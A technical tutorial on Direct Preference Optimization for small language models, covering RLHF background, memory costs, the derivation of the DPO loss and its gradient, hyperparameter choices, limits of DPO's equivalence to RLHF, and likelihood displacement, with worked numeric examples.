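# Direct Preference Optimization for the Persona and Reasoning of Small Language Models

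## Small models, post-training and preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made chatbots such as ChatGPT easy to talk to. They tested it on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers have since used it to change a model's persona (the stable manner, traits and apparent values it shows in conversation) and how well it reasons.

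The models on which DPO was first tested would still count as small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, this included most models below 10 billion parameters. Below, "small model" means a model of up to about that size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that individuals can also afford to train such models further on a desktop graphics card, which is a large part of DPO's appeal.

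### Answers as probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to the prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, and the term is also used for the model in training.

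The product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so everybody works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. Each additional token adds a term that is at most zero, so a long answer normally has a much lower log-probability than a short one, however good it is.

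### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, using the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a post-trained version of the same model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds his dates in office, and stops.

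Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. SFT raises the probability of everything in the examples, including their weaknesses, and never shows the model an answer to avoid. Preference training, the stage that includes DPO, contrasts better answers with worse ones. A third stage, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), often follows. In RLVR, the model attempts problems and a program checks the results by comparing a final number or running a test. GRPO, a common algorithm for this stage, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. RLVR has helped most on problems where the model writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

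Tülu 3 was trained in this order. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts its data at roughly a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. This order is common but not required. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model from 2025, centred on reinforcement learning, with supervised training both before and after it. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, November 2026) describes recipes in which developers train many specialist models and then merge their skills into one. Few people with a single graphics card will copy that, and the three-stage order remains the easiest to reason about.

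### Classical RLHF

DPO is easiest to understand by comparison with the procedure it was meant to shorten. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for that procedure, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

1. **Demonstrations.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This is SFT, on about 13,000 prompts.
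2. **A reward model.** For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a second language model, with its output layer changed to give a single score, so that the answer the contractors preferred would score higher.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The SFT model wrote answers to 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to score better.

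The gap between two of the reward model's scores represents the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one about 73% and a gap of three about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. The preference labels are noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

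Without a constraint, the policy in the third step can move outside the limited range of answers the reward model was trained on and find text that scores well but reads badly. The researchers therefore kept a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and penalized the policy at each token for departing from it. The penalty is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, multiplied by a factor called beta. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this difference is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues add that without the penalty, the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

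Human labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which made a strong case for post-training small models. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the preference is not evidence that the small model knew as much. On TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger versions improved.

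### What has to fit in memory

Besides the models above, PPO needs a value model, or critic. At each token, the critic predicts the answer's final score, which lets PPO estimate how much each token raised or lowered the expected score. DPO uses only the policy and the reference model.

| Model | Job | In PPO | In DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | the model in training | trained | trained |
| Reference model | anchor for the policy | frozen | frozen |
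| Reward model | scores whole answers | frozen | absent |
| Value model | predicts the score from each token on | trained | absent |

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit numbers, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives 29.9 GiB for the weights, another 29.9 GiB for the gradients (the direction to move each weight) and 59.8 GiB for the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages per weight. The total is about 120 GiB, excluding the reference model and the activations (the intermediate results of the computation).

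The same arithmetic for a 3-billion-parameter assistant gives about 48 GB for a model in training and 12 GB for a frozen one. DPO needs 60 GB plus activations, and PPO with four models of equal size needs 120 GB plus activations. A typical gaming card has 24 GB or less. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimated that full PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama would need about 220 GB, and they did not run it because of the cost.

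The reference model can also be removed from memory before training. Its weights never change, so a program can compute and store its log-probabilities for every answer once, then unload the model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, says this saves about half of peak memory. That looks high for full training, because by the arithmetic above the reference model takes 12 GB of the 60 GB, or a fifth, and counting activations lowers that share further. A measurement in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) supports the lower figure. On an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO peaked at 77 GB per card and SimPO, a variant with no reference model, peaked at 69 GB.

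LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves much more memory. It leaves the original weights fixed, trains a pair of thin matrices beside each chosen weight matrix, and adds their product to it. For a square matrix with 3,072 rows, a rank-16 pair holds about 98,000 numbers, roughly 1% of the original 9.4 million. Only the added matrices need gradients and optimiser averages. The frozen weights of a 3-billion-parameter model take about 6 GB in 16-bit numbers, which leaves room for activations on a 24 GB card. The reference model needs no extra memory, since switching off the added matrices recovers it. According to Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret*, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA to match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute, given the right settings.

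LoRA also weakens the memory argument for DPO, because it helps PPO just as much. Santacroce and colleagues used it to bring PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama down to 68 GB, which fits on one 80 GB data-centre card. But PPO still has to generate answers during training. In that LoRA run, each sample took 18.75 seconds, with 17.23 spent generating and scoring text and 1.52 updating weights. DPO skips the generation and the work of keeping a sampler, a scorer and a critic running together. For someone with one or two cards, this probably matters more than saving memory. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation shows how to start a DPO run on a 0.6-billion-parameter model in a few lines of code.

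The drawback of this saving is that basic DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas PPO trains on answers the current policy has just written (on-policy data). Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that samples both answers from the reference model and asks people to choose between them, so that the pairs are at least close to what the policy would write when training starts. They also expected practitioners to reuse public datasets, where the answers commonly come from other models or from people. Training on such off-policy data can teach the small model about text it would hardly ever have produced.

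### Two preference pairs

The simplest pair in Hugging Face's documentation has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue" and the rejected answer "green". One word differs and there is one thing to learn. Real answers are seldom so tidy. Suppose a developer wants a 3-billion-parameter assistant with a plain, unexcited manner, and writes this pair:

| | Persona pair |
|---|---|
| Prompt | My bread came out dense. What went wrong? |
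| Chosen | The dough probably did not rise long enough. Next time, wait until it has doubled in size, even if that takes longer than the recipe says. If it still does not rise, the yeast may be old. |
| Rejected | What a great question! Don't worry, this happens to everyone! The dough probably did not rise long enough. Next time, wait until it has doubled in size, even if that takes longer than the recipe says! If it still does not rise, the yeast may be old. Happy baking! |

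Both answers give the same advice, but the chosen one has 37 words and the rejected one has 49, so the pair fits the rule "be brief" as well as it fits "be plain". It also fits "never use an exclamation mark" and "never reassure anybody", and the developer may regret that last rule if a user is in distress. Even a thousand pairs built the same way would not show which rule the developer meant. Pairs in which the plain answer is longer would help, as would pairs in which it is also kind.

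For reasoning, the developer might take a sum in which the digits carry:

| | Reasoning pair |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is 48 + 37 + 26? |
| Chosen | Add the ones: 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Write 1 and carry 2. Add the tens and the carried 2: 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11. The sum is 111. |
| Rejected | Add the ones: 8 + 7 + 6 = 21. Write 1. Add the tens: 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The sum is 91. |

Both chains of thought are identical up to "Write 1", so any difference between their log-probabilities comes from the tokens after it. There the rejected answer leaves out the carried 2. It is also shorter, this time because the mistake is an omission, and a model trained on many such pairs could learn to write more steps without getting them right. It could also learn to mention carrying in sums where nothing is carried. Santacroce and colleagues found a similar shortcut in data from the StackExchange question sites, where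 the most up-voted answers were longer on average and the reward models trained on them became trivial.

The two pairs also differ in what can label them. A program can check whether an answer ends in 111, so the developer could sample the assistant eight times on the same sum and pair a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers would be on-policy and no person would have to read them, though the program would miss a faulty derivation that happened to end in the right number. Judging whether an answer about bread is plain-spoken takes a person or, far more cheaply, an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one.

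Researchers also use LLM judges to evaluate finished models, and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. The win rate depends on how ties are counted. In one test by Santacroce and colleagues, with GPT-4 as judge, a PPO-trained model beat an SFT model in 47% of comparisons and lost in 39%, so its win rate was 47%, or 55% if ties are excluded.

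## How the DPO loss is derived and what one update does

The optimization problem that PPO works on in classical RLHF has an exact solution in theory, which gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this solution to get a formula that takes any policy and gives the reward for which it is optimal. The policy can therefore replace the reward model and be trained directly on the comparisons.

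### From a reward to the best policy

PPO tries to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ generates for them. The reward is $r(x,y)$, the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it.

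The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's own answers, of the log-ratio between the two models, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ leaves a single logarithm (here without the arguments $x$ and $y$, to save space):

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\;e^{\,r/\beta}}\right]$$

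If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be another KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best policy would simply be the denominator. But the denominator does not add up to one over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs that:

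$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy. Dividing by it adds a constant to the objective and leaves the minimum where it was. The best policy, $\pi^*$, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a prompt had only three possible answers.

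| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Best policy, beta 1 | Best policy, beta 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

C has a higher reward than B, but with beta at 1 the best policy still writes B more often because the reference model gave C such a low probability. Lowering beta to 0.1 would make the best policy write C more than 99.9% of the time.

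Earlier work in reinforcement learning had already derived this formula, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens each.

### From the best policy to a loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward sum is still there, but it now stands alone in a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. This matters because of how RLHF turns rewards into preferences. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ is

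$$p(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_c)}}{e^{\,r(x,y_c)}+e^{\,r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which converts reward gaps to probabilities, as in a classical reward model. Substituting the reward formula for both rewards gives two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms with opposite signs, which cancel.

The three-answer table shows the cancellation. At a beta of 1, the log ratios of the best policy to the reference model are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z$, which is 0.77. The differences between the rewards are unchanged, so $Z$ isn't needed.

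What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and to look for the weights that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, and it gives the DPO loss, an average over the pairs in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_c)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_\theta(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

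Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training. The margin $m$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, so the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way does not limit which rewards DPO can learn, as long as the reference model gives every answer nonzero probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt lead to the same preferences and the same best policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one with $Z(x)=1$, which is the one the implicit reward represents.

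### The gradient

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(g_c-g_r)\big]$$

Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability under the policy, and $g_r$ is that of the rejected answer's.

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales this change. It is the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering of the pair, so a pair the model ranks badly has more influence than one it already ranks well. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy and the reference model are identical at first, which makes the margin zero. The weight rises to 0.77 if the margin drops to −1.2. Once the margin reaches 5, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no effect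 on the update.

The weight is not a refinement that one can leave out. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without it and found that the model could degenerate. (Anyone who follows the derivation in their appendix will find this weight with its sign reversed. The formula in the body of their paper is the correct one.)

In the earlier example of the sum 48 + 37 + 26, the opening tokens that the two answers share have equal gradients, which cancel exactly. The whole update comes from the tokens after the point where the answers diverge, where the mistake is. In the persona pair, both answers about dense bread contain the same advice, but in the rejected one it follows "What a great question!", so the contexts differ and the gradients cancel only partially. The update also makes good advice somewhat less likely after a gushing opening, which is probably harmless here but is not what the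 developer meant to teach.

### A worked example

Take beta as 0.1 and a pair for which the reference model prefers the wrong answer.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability after training | −38 | −45 |
| Change | +2 | −10 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2. Training has reduced the loss on this pair from $\log 2$, or 0.693, to $\log(1+e^{-1.2})$, or 0.263, and the weight from 0.5 to 0.23.

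The chosen answer is now about 7 times more likely than at the start, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. Most of the margin came from lowering the rejected answer's probability. The loss does not depend on how the 12 points are divided between the two answers. Log-probabilities of −42 and −49 would give the same margin and loss, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than at the start. This happens in practice, and a later section discusses it.

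The margin is also relative to the reference model, so it is easy to misread a positive margin as meaning that the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one. If training had stopped at log-probabilities of −38 for the chosen answer and −36 for the rejected one, the margin would be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training. A program that counts a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive would count this one, even though the rejected answer would still be about seven times more probable than the chosen one.

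### The training run

As an algorithm, DPO has few steps.

1. Collect prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Ideally the SFT model wrote both. If the answers come from a public dataset and the model that wrote them is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference model, so that the data are not too alien to it.
2. Run the reference model over every pair once and store two numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of the two answers. The prompt's own tokens do not count.
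3. Start the policy as a copy of the reference model. The loss should be 0.693 on every pair. A first value far from that usually means a mistake, such as formatting the prompt differently for the two models.
4. Take a batch of pairs, compute the policy's log-probabilities, and update the weights to lower the average loss.
5. Repeat until the policy has seen each pair about once (one epoch), then test it on answers that it writes itself.

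The loss itself takes two lines:

```
margin = beta * ((policy_chosen - ref_chosen) - (policy_rejected - ref_rejected))
loss = -log(sigmoid(margin)).mean()
```

Nothing in steps 2 to 4 generates text, so the run gives little warning if the model's own answers go wrong.

### Beta, learning rate, epochs and LoRA rank

Beta was originally the weight on a KL penalty, but the DPO loss does not compute the KL divergence. In the loss, beta sets how much a difference in log-probability changes the predicted preference. The table repeats the worked example with the same log-probabilities and three values of beta.

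| Beta | Margin | Loss | Weight left on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.635 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.263 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With beta at 0.5, a pair has almost no effect on training after a shift of 12 points. At 0.01 it still has nearly its full effect after the same shift, and the optimiser keeps driving the two answers apart. Beta also multiplies the whole gradient, but Adam-type optimisers rescale gradients and largely undo that. Its main effect is on how far the policy must move before the pairs stop affecting it. Lambert adds that the dataset and beta fix this distance in advance, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty during training. The experiments on over-optimisation test how well beta restrains the policy in practice.

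Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and recent work on small models uses similar values. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and chose 0.2. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), whose models include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, compares 0.1 with 0.05 as a more aggressive setting. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports a lower value, 0.01, for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is slightly larger than a small model.

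The most useful small sweep of beta is in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which trained the 8-billion-parameter Ministral on 2,540 pairs. A beta of 0.1 gave the best accuracy on a legal test set, compared with 71.8% at 0.05 and 70.1% at 0.01. At 0.01 the model also lost some of its ability to follow instructions, and its answers were less concise. The differences are a few points on a single random seed, and three seeds of the project's final model varied by about 0.6 points. The drop at 0.01 is therefore probably real, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.05 may not be.

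The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is very small for fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues raised it to one millionth (1e-6) over the first 150 steps, with batches of 64 pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses half that rate (5e-7) with batches of 32, then gradually lowers it. One reason to keep the rate small is that log-probabilities add up over tokens. If both answers have 300 tokens, the 12-point shift in the worked example requires a change of only 0.02 per token.

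LoRA runs use learning rates about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. The small-model study of SFT and DPO tried rates between 5e-6 and 2e-5 and chose 5e-6. On the legal task, 5e-6 was too low to reach a good solution in three epochs, while 5e-5 made the gradients spike on pairs that involved refusals.

How many epochs to run depends mostly on how many pairs there are. At 32 pairs per batch, one epoch over 2,540 pairs is only about 80 updates. The legal model scored 69.8% after one epoch, did best after three, and lost half a point on held-out data after a fourth. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses two epochs. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), which trains the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, runs one to four and keeps the checkpoint that solves the most held-out problems at the first attempt. Choosing a checkpoint this way is worth copying because it takes little extra compute.

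LoRA rank sets how many independent directions of change the added matrices allow. It seems to matter least of the four settings. On the legal task, a rank of 8 scored 71.0%, 32 was best, and 64 brought no improvement. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found roughly the same results at 16 and 64. Another setting, alpha, scales the added matrices' contribution. *Learning from Saturated Data* sets it to twice the rank, which is a common rule.

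None of these numbers is safe to copy without a test. Mahadik (2026) ran a dense grid of settings across several sizes of one model family in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings that worked on one dataset did not carry over to another. The settings that minimised the loss on held-out pairs were only weakly related to those that did best on downstream benchmarks. This makes sense because the loss measures how the model ranks two answers it is given, not the quality of what it writes. Scores from checkpoints partway through a run were a better guide for choosing settings.

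### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy

According to the derivation, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference probabilities match the real ones. If they match for every pair of answers, the gaps in implicit reward equal the gaps in true reward, and $\pi^*$ is the only policy with that property. This result requires preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, enough data on the answers the policy might give, and a policy flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$.

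Real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) mentions cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different quality decides each comparison. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce a cycle. People also differ in their preferences, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that treating all annotators as one tends to skew the trained model towards the majority.

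The formula for the best policy shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the plain answer about bread, 40% prefer the effusive one, and the reference model writes each equally often. Those odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of 0.41. With beta at 0.1, the best policy raises the odds to the tenth power, which gives 58 to 1, so it writes the plain answer 98% of the time. RLHF shares this weakness, because classical reward models normally rest on Bradley-Terry too. A developer who labels every persona pair alone, or with one LLM judge and a fixed description, largely avoids it.

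Labels from a program cause a different problem. If a correct sum always beats an incorrect one, the preference probability is 1, which no finite reward gap can produce, so the loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. The same happens when each pair has only one human label, because the data doesn't record that 23% of people would have disagreed. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a variant, IPO, that drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and gives the margin a finite target. At a beta of 0.1, IPO's target is a shift of 5 points between the two log-probabilities, so it would have reduced the shift of 12 in the worked example.

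Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence holds only if the best RLHF policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. This is too strong as a statement about the optimum, because the derivation uses gaps in reward and never needs the chosen answer to be more probable. When the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, RLHF and DPO both end at a policy that still favours it, and Yang and colleagues grant this for RLHF.

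Training may stall on a pair before it reverses the reference model's ranking. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 40 below that of the rejected one. By the time the model being trained scores the two equally, the margin at a beta of 0.1 is already 4 and the weight on the pair's gradient has shrunk to 0.018. A gap this large can come from length alone, because a much longer answer has more tokens and so normally starts with a far lower log-probability.

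The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy with a small fixed dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only under global coverage, which requires a fixed constant $C$ such that no policy training could produce gives any answer more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. A language model gives every answer some probability, so such a $C$ exists, but it can be extremely large. If training could make an answer with a log-probability of −40 nearly certain, $C$ would have to be about $2\times10^{17}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

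PPO needs less coverage than DPO because it measures the KL divergence on answers the policy has just generated. This lets it keep the policy near the reference model, so coverage has to hold only in that neighbourhood. DPO compares the two models only on the answers in its dataset, which is 5,080 answers for 2,540 pairs, and its loss does not directly constrain any other answer. Song and colleagues show that under partial coverage, a policy trained this way can have infinite KL divergence from the reference model. Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers, so it needs the generation step that DPO had removed.

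Rafailov and colleagues derived the optimum for a policy that can adjust the probability of each answer to each prompt separately, an assumption that fits small models poorly. Real models have far fewer weights than there are possible answers, and changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three answers have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single weight. Raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely, while the third changes only because the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

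Suppose nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third. The first is better, so DPO raises the weight. With beta at 1, the probabilities move to 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.85. The second answer, which is the best, ends up with only 9%, even though the data were unlimited and every preference was sampled from the true rewards. If nearly all the data had compared the first answer with the second, DPO would have lowered the weight and the average reward would have risen to 2.20. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model improves the average in either case because it uses the rewards of the policy's own answers. With a limited policy, DPO's result depends on how often each kind of comparison appears in the data.

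The same paper tests a corrected method, AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to account for what the policy cannot represent. Training with plain DPO on a general preference dataset raised accuracy at ranking the pairs in RewardBench 2 by 14% for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 1-billion one, but lowered it by 8% for a 0.6-billion Qwen3. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32%, 43% and 18%, respectively. The two smaller models gained more from the correction, as the theory would suggest, but three models from two families are limited evidence.

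In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) explain why a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too small. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which is a harder function to learn. If the reward model is accurate but the policy is too weak, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and sampling fresh pairs during training may not close the gap. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage.

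Shi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weakened reward model. A developer with a 3-billion-parameter assistant and no good reward model is probably limited by both the policy and the reward model, and in that case they find that neither method is generally better.

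Small datasets also hurt DPO more than they hurt a reward model. If only a few features of an answer drive people's preferences, a reward model can exploit that, while a DPO policy has to learn a target that mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities. In a constructed two-token task, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error scales as $d/n$ and the reward model's as $k\log d/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ the number of features and $k$ the number that matter. They cite an estimate that $k$ is between 4% and 8% of $d$. With 4,096 features, 5% of which matter, DPO's error would be about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. In their tests on GPT-2 Large, the reward model came to outperform DPO's implicit reward as they cut the data from 9,000 pairs towards 1,000.

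## Why a preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so training on the pair from the worked example could also have ended with log-probabilities of −42 and −52.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability after training | −42 | −52 |
| Change | −2 | −17 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × change) | −0.2 | −1.7 |

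The margin is −0.2 − (−1.7) = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The preferred answer is about 7 times less likely than at the start. In the earlier version of the example, it became about 7 times more likely, but the loss was higher, at 0.263, so comparing the runs by loss alone would favor the one that made the preferred answer less likely.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training along with the loss. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen answer's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout. A developer who watches only the loss and the margin will miss this decline, but logging `policy_chosen - ref_chosen`, from the code for the loss, will show it.

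### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability that the two answers in a pair lose together goes to other answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates this with three answers, A, B and C. Training on the pair A and B lowers their raw scores and leaves C's unchanged, so C becomes more probable when the scores are rescaled to sum to one. The loss does not include C, which may be a bad answer.

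Which answers become more likely depends on how the model represents text. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A higher score means a higher probability.

When both answers are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two have in common cancels. Razin and colleagues prove that every other token then gains log-probability according to the inner product of its unembedding with this difference, plus an amount that is the same for all of them.

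Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is. Let the unembeddings be (1, 1) for "No", (2, 0) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is (−1, 1). Its inner products with the unembeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 0, −2 and 2, so "Yes" gains most.

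| Steps along the difference | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.668 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.513 |

The loss falls in every row. The probability of "No" rises slightly at first, but then most of it shifts to "Yes". The plotted run has the same rise and decline.

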